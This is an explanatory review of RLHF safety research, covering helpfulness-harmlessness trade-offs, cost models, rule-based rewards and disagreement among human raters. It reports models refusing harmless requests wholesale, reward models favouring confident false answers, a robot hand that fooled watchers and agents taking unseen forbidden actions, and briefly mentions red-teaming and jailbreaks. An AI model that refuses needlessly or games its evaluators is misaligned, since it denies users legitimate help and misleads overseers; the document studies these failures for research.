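*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at Anthropic to train one model to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Developers call such attacks *red-teaming*. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

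The comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. If someone asks for a plan to rob a bank, the most helpful reply is a good plan and the least harmful is a refusal. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Those trained on both learned to favour help in ordinary conversations and polite refusals of harmful requests, and larger models handled the mixture better. Models trained on both also gave lower scores to replies that people in a separate study had labelled harmful, although those replies probably differed a lot from the ones in their training data.

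The language models trained against these reward models had more trouble. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because refusing is easy to learn. A model only has to recognise a harmful request and decline, whereas being helpful takes more sophistication. Training therefore raised harmlessness to the top of the range in the human data while helpfulness still had room to improve.

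The data collection method made this worse. In red-teaming conversations, crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from it, so the conversations grew more harmful and contained few examples of a good reply to a bad request. The researchers would have liked a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps talked the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised other developers to have people choose the better reply instead.

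These models are long out of date, but the experiment shows a lasting problem with comparing answers on harm alone. A flat refusal is very hard to beat in such a comparison, so the data can't show when a refusal was unnecessary. Developers can learn that only from comparisons where a refusal can lose to another answer.

### Separate scores for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) kept judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separate throughout training. Raters first labelled each answer safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which ranged from violence and self-harm to lying and political controversy. The raters then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

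The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a second network, the *cost model*, to predict harm. For each pair of answers, its loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(c_1 - c_2) - \ln \sigma(s_1 c_1) - \ln \sigma(s_2 c_2)$$

where *c*₁ is the cost of the answer that the rater ranked as more harmful, *c*₂ is the cost of the other, and each *s* is 1 if the rater labelled that answer unsafe and −1 if safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which falls as the more harmful answer's cost rises above the other's. The other two terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. The labels thus provide the fixed zero point that comparisons alone lack. On test data from all rounds of training, the cost model put 86 per cent of answers on the correct side of zero and ranked 70 per cent of pairs correctly.

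Some evidence suggests that judging helpfulness and safety separately helps. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the labelling scheme that Dai and colleagues used, found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and its safety label. Raters also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0 per cent) and safety (66.5 per cent) separately than when they made one overall choice (61.7 per cent).

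#### A limit or a weight

Developers can combine the two scores by subtracting a weighted cost from the helpfulness, or they can set a limit on cost and look for the most helpful answer within it. The two methods can lead to different answers. Suppose a user asks how to clear a badly blocked drain. One answer is a refusal, one explains a slow but safe method, and one recommends a powerful mixture that gives off toxic fumes. The numbers in this table are made up.

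| Answer | Helpfulness | Cost | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 1.5 | Total, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | −4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Safe method | 5 | −1 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Toxic mixture | 10 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The toxic mixture wins with a weight of 1, the refusal wins with a weight of 2, and they tie at 1.5. No weight makes the safe method win. But if the developer rules out every answer with a cost above zero, the safe method wins because it is the more helpful of the two remaining answers.

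Dai and colleagues wanted a limit of this kind, but they could not easily guarantee that every possible answer would respect it. They therefore limited the average cost instead:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where *r* is the helpfulness score, *c* the cost, *d* the limit and 𝔼 an average over prompts and answers. This is much weaker. In the drain example, a model that refuses a third of the time and recommends the toxic mixture the rest of the time has an average cost of exactly zero. Its average helpfulness is 7, compared with 5 for always giving the safe method. If we ignore the drift penalty, an average limit of zero therefore favours a model that gives dangerous advice two times out of three. A stricter limit of −3, which Dai and colleagues used after their first round of training, reduces this to one time in six, but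 the model then refuses in all the other cases.

An average limit is also closer to a weighted sum than it seems. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, the method trains the model to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big]$$

and adjusts the weight λ along the way. The weight rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. With the drift penalty included, some fixed weight would in theory lead to the same model, but the developer would have to find it by trial and error.

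#### Did the limit work?

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds. On a test that included many dangerous requests, raters judged 53.1 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5 per cent of the final model's. The final model's ratings imply that people would prefer its answers to the original's about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

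The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and the researchers tested no weights between 1 and 2, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have done as well.

The safety results also depend on the researchers' idea of harm. About 200 people applied to be raters, and the 70 who were hired had to match the researchers' answers at least 90 per cent of the time. The low rate of harmful answers therefore shows that the model learned the researchers' standard, which other people may not share.

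Later methods try to improve on a limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two. HC-RLHF (2025) seeks a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make it harder for very safe answers to offset dangerous ones. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as it writes.

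### Written rules for refusing

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that raters' comparisons could be a poor way to teach a model when and how to refuse. For example, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

In one experiment, a model trained on human safety comparisons refused every harmless request in the test and so got a perfect score for safety. Only a third of the sets of answers to harmless requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the data contained about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Although safety comparisons made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training data, they made it score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand.

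Their alternative was to write the rules down. A policy assigns each type of request to one of three responses: comply, refuse briefly, or refuse gently while acknowledging the person's distress. The researchers broke these responses down into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgemental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward is

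$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

where *r* is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is mostly the probability that statement *i* is true, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated good, flawed and forbidden answers to the same prompts and adjusted the weights until the total reward put them in the right order. They needed only 518 answers labelled by people, which they used to improve the instructions for the language model doing the grading.

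Mu and colleagues add a rubric with learned weights to an ordinary reward model. They return to written criteria for the part of safety that people can state, and use rankings for the rest of an answer's quality. They expect rules to work less well for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay.

The researchers then judged answers from three versions of a large model without knowing which version had written each one.

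| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Mu and colleagues conclude that the rules gave the best balance, but this depends on how they combined the two percentages into a score, which gives equal weight to avoiding dangerous answers and avoiding needless refusals. By that score, the model with no safety training also beats the one trained on human safety comparisons. On a separate set of dangerous requests, automatic checks found unsafe answers 4 to 5 per cent of the time with the rules and 0.2 to 1.2 per cent with human comparisons. A developer who thinks one dangerous answer is worse than ten needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human comparisons.

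The judges also knew the policy well, so their verdicts measure how closely each model followed it, not whether the policy was good. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy.

Developers have since relied more on written policies, and some have stopped treating safety as a choice between complying and refusing. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions". The reward penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for serious violations, and scores the remaining answers on helpfulness. This resembles a safety limit on each answer, so an answer that explains a safe way to clear a drain could score higher than either a refusal or one that recommends a toxic mixture.

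### Who judges what as harmful

Someone has to decide what counts as harm before a policy can forbid it, and people often disagree about it. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 per cent of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues checked.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google (2023) examined such disagreements in more detail. They collected ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After removing 19 raters for poor work, they had ratings of every conversation from 104 people in the United States. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made that person's rating of the conversation "unsafe". Of all the ratings, 33 per cent were unsafe, just over 60 per cent were safe and 6 per cent were unsure.

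Safety experts at the company also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 per cent of them. In 30 per cent of conversations, only the experts said "unsafe", and in 4 per cent, only the majority did. A developer who relied on a majority vote would miss many conversations that worried the experts. But the experts also write the rating guidelines, and the questions covered matters such as promoting a brand, which few people would call dangerous. Some of the disagreement may reflect the experts' knowledge of company policy more than better judgement of harm.

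#### Large differences on one item, small ones on average

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings together with a larger set, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent called this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence in the United States explains the gap. They chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how large such gaps usually are.

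A study of images found much smaller differences on average. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Raters from at least 20 of these groups scored each of 1,000 AI-generated images and its prompt for harm on a five-point scale. The table shows the chance that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference.

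| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 above ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but the age difference is too small to matter in practice. The groups also differed less when predicting how harmful other people would find an image than when reporting their own reactions, so a developer's results will depend partly on which question the raters answer.

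Agreement between individual raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which earlier raters, trained in a safety policy, had disagreed. People would probably agree more about a random selection.

Differences between demographic groups explain only part of the variation in harm ratings. In the PluriHarms study, Li and colleagues found that ratings depended on both the prompt and the person, and that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than those based on a consensus. Some of the variation may be inconsistency, since people sometimes give similar prompts very different scores. The raters judged requests without seeing any answers. Their scores show which requests alarm people in the United States, but a model can respond to an alarming request in a harmless way.

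### What raters cannot know

People can disagree about whether an image is harmful even when they all see it clearly. But if raters lack the facts they need, they may all agree and still be wrong.

The clearest examples of what raters cannot see come from specialist subjects. A rater with no training in chemistry can't tell whether instructions for making a poison would work, and a rater who doesn't write software may miss a security flaw in a program. Raters often skip even simple checks. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

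A reward model trained on such choices can learn to score confident mistakes highly. In one of Bai and colleagues' tests, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know. In the other, it gives a fluent explanation that puts the number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The reward model scored the false explanation much higher. The test may have been unusually hard, because the researchers had written both replies and the reward model had been trained only on text by language models. But the three comparisons it misjudged most confidently all included a misleading reply that sounded knowledgeable.

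Developers can hire chemists, doctors and programmers as raters. These experts can tell whether instructions would work, but they don't know who will read them. The same list of dangerous drug combinations could help a nurse prevent a death or help a murderer cause one. It also matters whether the murderer could have found the list in a library. One way to estimate how much help a model gives is to compare what people can do with and without it, which takes far longer than ranking two answers.

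Harms are also harder to detect and correct when they are rare. If one answer in 10,000 would lead to serious harm, a rater who reads 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones. If a reward model gets one pair in 10,000 badly wrong, with a loss of 5, its average loss rises by only 0.0005, so correcting the mistake barely reduces that average. Yet at that rate, a service that gives 100 million answers a day would give 10,000 harmful ones. Red-teaming helps because testers deliberately look for such cases, though they can find only the kinds they think of. Bai and colleagues suggest that penalising bad behaviour more strongly than the usual reward does might also improve a model's worst answers.

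Some harm appears only after the rater has judged the answer. A rater may like an answer that reassures someone about a symptom, but that person may learn months later that she should have seen a doctor. A chatbot could also send a lonely person many kind replies that each look harmless but together encourage him to confide in it instead of in friends. Ranking those replies one at a time would not reveal the problem, so researchers would have to follow the person over time to detect it.

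Agents create a similar problem, because the harm may lie in an action that the final answer doesn't mention. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object fooled people who were watching it, and an agent may take thousands of steps that nobody watches. A program can check some of this behaviour, such as whether the agent opened a file it had no permission to read. People still have to judge the unclear cases, and they need a record of what the agent did. Developers therefore test agents' safety by giving them tasks and examining what they do.

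## When raters disagree

Giving raters more facts settles some disagreements, but two people who know all the facts may still prefer different answers. Developers often take a majority vote or train a *pooled reward model*, which treats many raters' judgements as if they came from one slightly inconsistent person. Both methods make more sense when the raters in the minority made mistakes than when they wanted something different.

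### Five reasons for a split vote

Suppose a user asks for a joke about her boss for his leaving party. The model offers a short pun about his love of spreadsheets and a long story about his drinking. Raters could disagree about which is better for several reasons. One may have skimmed the story and missed the drinking. The request doesn't say whether the joke is for a speech, so another may assume the user wants to share it with a friend. If the instructions ask for the "funnier" joke, some raters will pick the one that amuses them and others the one that would amuse the guests. Some raters like puns more than others do. Some think it is wrong to joke in public about a man's drinking, while others think a good roast should spare nobody.

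The data contains the same split vote in every case, but each reason calls for a different response.

| Reason for the split | Evidence for it | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The rater changes her answer on a second look | Ask her again, or outvote her |
| An ambiguous request | The split disappears when the request gives more detail | Train the model to ask, or to cover both readings |
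| Different readings of the criterion | Raters explain "funnier" in different ways | Define the word, or ask two separate questions |
| Different tastes | The split persists, but neither side thinks the other is mistaken | Give each user what that user likes |
| Conflicting values | The split persists, and each side thinks the other is wrong | Settle on a rule openly |

These tests can mislead, because people with no settled opinion also change their answers. How people read is another clue. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers, so raters had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

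Raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly than raters who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and went back and forth between the two answers more often. They also read at least as much of the text. This suggests that hesitation causes more of the disagreements than carelessness does, though the differences are small. Raters also tended to skip the ends of answers, especially of the answer they rejected, so they could have missed something important.

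### The case against treating disagreement as error

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that disagreement is information and not just noise. Their raters read medical sentences and chose how two terms in each sentence were related. All of them chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They split over a sentence reporting that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War. A careful reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but the link isn't explicit, and a developer can take the split as a sign that the sentence is a poor training example.

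The usual remedy for low agreement was to write more detailed guidelines. Aroyo and Welty found that this raised agreement without improving quality, because it forced raters into choices they did not believe in. One set of guidelines from 2002 required raters to treat geographical relations as fixed, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital had to be labelled as meaning that she was located there.

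Experts were not clearly better than the crowd. They tended to mark a relation they knew to be true even when the sentence did not express it, whereas the crowd read more literally. The pattern of answers became stable only with about 15 to 20 raters per sentence, although standard practice was to use one for most examples.

Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that truth is entirely relative outside mathematics, but their examples do not support this. People can reasonably disagree about what a sentence expresses, but whether antibiotics cure typhus does not depend on what people think. Their more modest claim, that disagreement can be meaningful, has held up better. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the field still mistakes meaningful disagreement for technical noise.

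### How often each reason occurs

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two large preference datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer out of five. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if raters favoured different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this standard, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

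They then read samples of the disputed pairs and identified likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause, so each column adds up to about 160 per cent.

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Factual mistakes and other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
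| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

In one case, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One answer described the database, and the other displayed a command line ready for instructions. Both are sensible readings of the request.

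Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. The table supports this, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately with one another about those causes (nearly 0.6, where chance would give 0). A disagreement that seems to be about length could also come from an error, for example if a rater chose the longer answer because it looked thorough and never reached the mistake in its last paragraph.

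Conflicts of value appear mainly in the rows about refusals. Disagreements over refusals are much more common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. A dataset of ordinary requests for recipes and code would be of little use for measuring how often people's values conflict.

### Asking people what they want

Kirk and colleagues designed their PRISM dataset to find such conflicts. They asked participants to hold some conversations about their own values, some about topics that people in their community would argue over, and some about anything they liked. Participants scored 68,371 answers in 8,011 conversations, without guidelines on what made an answer good.

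Almost everyone in the survey wanted a model to be factual and fluent, but people disagreed about whether it should be aligned with their values. Ratings of that goal averaged 54 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 26, compared with standard deviations of 14 to 16 for qualities such as factuality. Participants' backgrounds had some influence on which topics they raised, but people from diverse backgrounds raised each topic, so a developer can't infer what someone wants to discuss just from their age or religion. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated, so the study may understate how much people differ.

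*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the same 1,500 people wrote when asked to instruct an AI system in their own words. Of these, 49 per cent asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter mentioned any other single value. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because the answers averaged 40 words and recorded what first came to mind. Almost everyone rated factuality as important in the same survey, so many of those who didn't mention truthfulness must still have wanted it.

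Opposite requests are better evidence of conflict. Some people wanted a model to behave like a human and others rejected this, and people were similarly divided over safety restrictions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that people meant different things by truthfulness: some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. Two raters who both choose "the more truthful answer" may therefore apply different standards. Many people also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers cannot record.

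Raters can only reveal a difference in values if the answers they compare differ on those values. In 2025, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed this problem with their *Community Alignment* dataset. They surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If every answer to a question about caring for elderly parents is based on the assumption that independence matters most, raters who put family duty first have no answer that reflects their view. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write varied answers, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons. Methods that learn varied preferences did better with such answers. However, answers written to differ will also divide people more often than ordinary answers do.

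### What a pooled reward model does

Suppose 60 per cent of people value answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 0.9. The other 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1.0. The average values are

$$\bar{u}_A = 0.6(1.0) + 0.4(0) = 0.60 \qquad\qquad \bar{u}_B = 0.6(0.9) + 0.4(1.0) = 0.94$$

B has a much higher average, but people choose A 60 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts these odds into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in A's favour, and collecting more comparisons would only confirm this gap. Reinforcement learning will then teach the language model to prefer A, which is slightly better for the majority and worthless to everyone else.

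*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains an assistant for school students who are applying to college, and asks customers which answers they prefer. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Most students then have a little less to read, but the poorest may lose their chance of affording college. The paper calls a student's income *hidden context*, meaning something that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model.

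A defender of pooling could reply that the average is no better, because it treats one person's 1.0 as equal to another's, when the 40 per cent may just express themselves more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always rank answers by their average value from comparisons alone, however many there are, so even a developer who wants the average cannot reliably get it from choices.

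#### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their *Borda count*. Under this voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate receives one point for every rival the voter ranks below it. An answer's Borda count therefore measures how often people prefer it to the other answers, on average. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often, that the data is unlimited and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

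The model's best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted total of wins equal its actual total in the data. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the answer that wins most often must receive the highest score.

With only two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, but adding a third answer can change the Borda result. Suppose everyone values answer C at 0.5. The larger group then ranks the answers A, B, C, and the smaller group ranks them B, C, A. The table shows how often people prefer the answer in each row.

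| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, with a fitted score about 0.31 above A's. The reward model therefore predicts that only 42 per cent of people prefer A to B, although nobody's preference between the two has changed and 60 per cent still prefer A.

The new order happens to match the average values, but the model has not measured how strongly anyone feels. The same reversal would occur if C were a slightly worse copy of B. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) calls such near-copies *clones* and points out that a chatbot's answers to one prompt may often be very similar. The choice of answers to show raters can therefore determine which one scores highest.

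Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the larger group falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A comes first again. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but members of the public may do so if they care how a chatbot treats a political subject.

Pooling works well when disagreement behaves like random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people's opinions vary around the average independently and in the same way for every answer, the fitted scores rank the answers by their average value. Slips may roughly meet this condition, but an answer that particularly divides people, like A, does not.

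#### Reward models that don't notice a dispute

Zhang and colleagues found that pooled reward models often give different scores to two answers that divide people evenly, although in theory the scores should be similar. One of their models, trained on the combined HelpSteer2 scores, put two answers 1.34 points apart on average when raters strongly favoured opposite answers, compared with 1.57 points when raters agreed which was better.

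The researchers also tried to use small gaps to detect disputes. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, ordinary reward models gave the disputed pair the smaller gap only 40 to 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Training on every rater's judgement instead of the majority's made little difference. This is probably because the network scores new answers by features such as length and layout, which can differ as much in a disputed pair as in an agreed one.

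*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from 150 pairs of answers. Three people estimated how many out of ten others would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared these estimates with a popular reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 for questions with one correct answer, such as the capital of France, and 0.57 for questions with several, such as the best season of the year. Retraining the reward model with simulated judgements from a language model raised the second correlation to 0.63. The test was small, and it used three people's guesses about public opinion instead of asking the public.

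Language models that act as judges have the same fault. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74 per cent of the pairs that raters disagreed on and 73 per cent of those they agreed on. On another benchmark, the researchers found 21 prompts where people were likely to disagree about whether a model should comply, and the judge favoured complying every time. If a developer had deliberately chosen a cautious policy, their model would score lower for following it.

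### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The Borda count lets an irrelevant third answer decide between two others, so it is natural to look for a better rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there is a limit to how good any rule can be. If a finite number of people rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
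- It always produces a complete and consistent group ranking. Ties are allowed, but if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A must rank at least as high as C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference for one option over another becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

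The Borda count violates the fourth condition, since adding C changed the order of A and B. Conitzer and colleagues say that the general lesson of later research is to relax this condition. Many reasonable rules then become available, but they can give different results. The researchers describe 23 voters with these rankings:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
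| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count chooses C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. *Instant run-off* eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. *Ranked pairs* uses the head-to-head majorities. Here they form a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest one, A's win over B, and chooses B.

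All three of these rules give up the fourth condition, but they still treat voters equally, in the sense that the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) therefore claims too much when it says the theorem can be used to prove that no AI system can treat all its users and human supervisors equally.

The theorem also applies only to methods that combine rankings. Averaging people's values is not covered by it, but averaging assumes that values are comparable between people. And the first condition is demanding, because real disagreements often follow a pattern. Suppose each rater has an ideal length for an answer and likes other answers less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority votes between pairs then never form a circle, provided there is an odd number of raters and no ties. This exception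 matters because length was the most common cause of disputes in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

Finally, a group only needs a single ranking if everyone must receive the same answer. A chatbot can give different people different answers.

### Alternatives to one pooled score

#### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the earlier example, it should learn that opinions of A vary widely while nearly everyone likes B. Zhang and colleagues trained such models. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, the best model identified the disputed one about 65 per cent of the time. That is useful for flagging cases that need attention, but it is far from reliable.

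Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labels showing which were which. They used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 per cent of these tests. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer did so in 32 per cent when it compared average scores, but in only 13 per cent when it compared scores near the bottom of each range. It judged helpfulness with 66 per cent accuracy, against 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

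*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* argues that comparisons alone cannot determine how much opinions vary, because doubling the average and spread of every answer's scores leaves the predicted choices unchanged. If answers are judged by their worst scores, a joke that half the audience loves will lose to one that everybody finds mildly amusing.

#### Choosing a jury

Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed *jury learning* in 2022. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge an item, and the developer chooses who sits on a simulated jury. For a question about insults aimed at women, for example, the developer might require that half the jurors be women. The verdict is the median of the jurors' predicted judgements.

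Conitzer and colleagues suggest that several real people could rank the same answers, and an explicit voting rule could combine their rankings before the reward model learns from them. They also show why a median can be harder to manipulate than an average. Suppose two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. The average is 5, but the third rater can lower it to 4 by dishonestly giving a 0. The median is 6 in both cases.

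A jury lets others see whose opinions the developer chose to count, but somebody still has to make that choice. Simulated jurors may also be poor substitutes for real ones. Demographic groups often differ only slightly on average in what they find harmful, so a model that relies heavily on age or ethnicity could produce stereotypes.

#### Protecting the worst-off group

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proposed training a separate reward model for each group of people with similar preferences, then improving the result for whichever group does worst:

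$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

Here π is the language model and *r_g* is the reward model for group *g*. In the earlier example, this method chooses B, because the less satisfied group then gets 0.9 instead of 0. The researchers reported large gains for minority groups with no loss to the majority. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that this and similar studies used simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies the researchers chose.

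The method gives a small group a lot of power. Suppose 99 per cent of people value one answer at 1.0 and the rest value it at 0.2, while everybody values a second answer at 0.3. The method chooses the second answer because its lowest score is higher. The groups' scores also may not be comparable, because comparisons do not fix a zero point. If one group's reward model happened to score everything 10 points higher, that group would no longer look like the worst off.

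#### A reward model for each person

A personal reward model takes information about the user as input, along with the prompt and the answer. It suits matters of taste, such as length, layout and humour, where giving one person what she likes does not harm anyone else. The developer needs enough data about each user, which raises privacy questions. For new users, the developer has to rely on other people's preferences.

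Personal models help less when people's values conflict. If one user wants instructions for tracking his wife's phone and other people think nobody should have them, training a model to satisfy him means siding with him against the others. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal by Kirk and colleagues for "personalisation within bounds", in which users adjust a model within limits that their community sets. The community still has to agree on those limits, which again requires combining people's judgements.

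Groups could also build separate systems. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who can't agree on a restaurant and split up. But they note that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals may conflict.

#### An answer that most people can accept

People who disagree about the best answer may agree on an acceptable one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. Either 1957 or 1963 can be a sensible answer, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

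The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on subjects where culture, religion or region might affect opinions. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants judged whether each answer was acceptable. On 79 per cent of prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

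That figure is less impressive than it looks because participants accepted answers often, in 625 of 963 judgements (65 per cent). If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence that the discarded answers had merit.

The results show how choosing a single winner per prompt can mislead. The answer in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although judges accepted B slightly more often than A overall (220 times against 212). With only three judges per prompt, ties must have been common. If ties always went to the first answer listed, A would win about 56 prompts even if judges accepted answers at random.

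A model can also write a new answer that more people accept. Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind trained one in 2022 to write statements that a group with different opinions could agree on. People preferred its statements to the best opinions written by group members more than 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to object to the result, which suggests the model was responding to what people had said.

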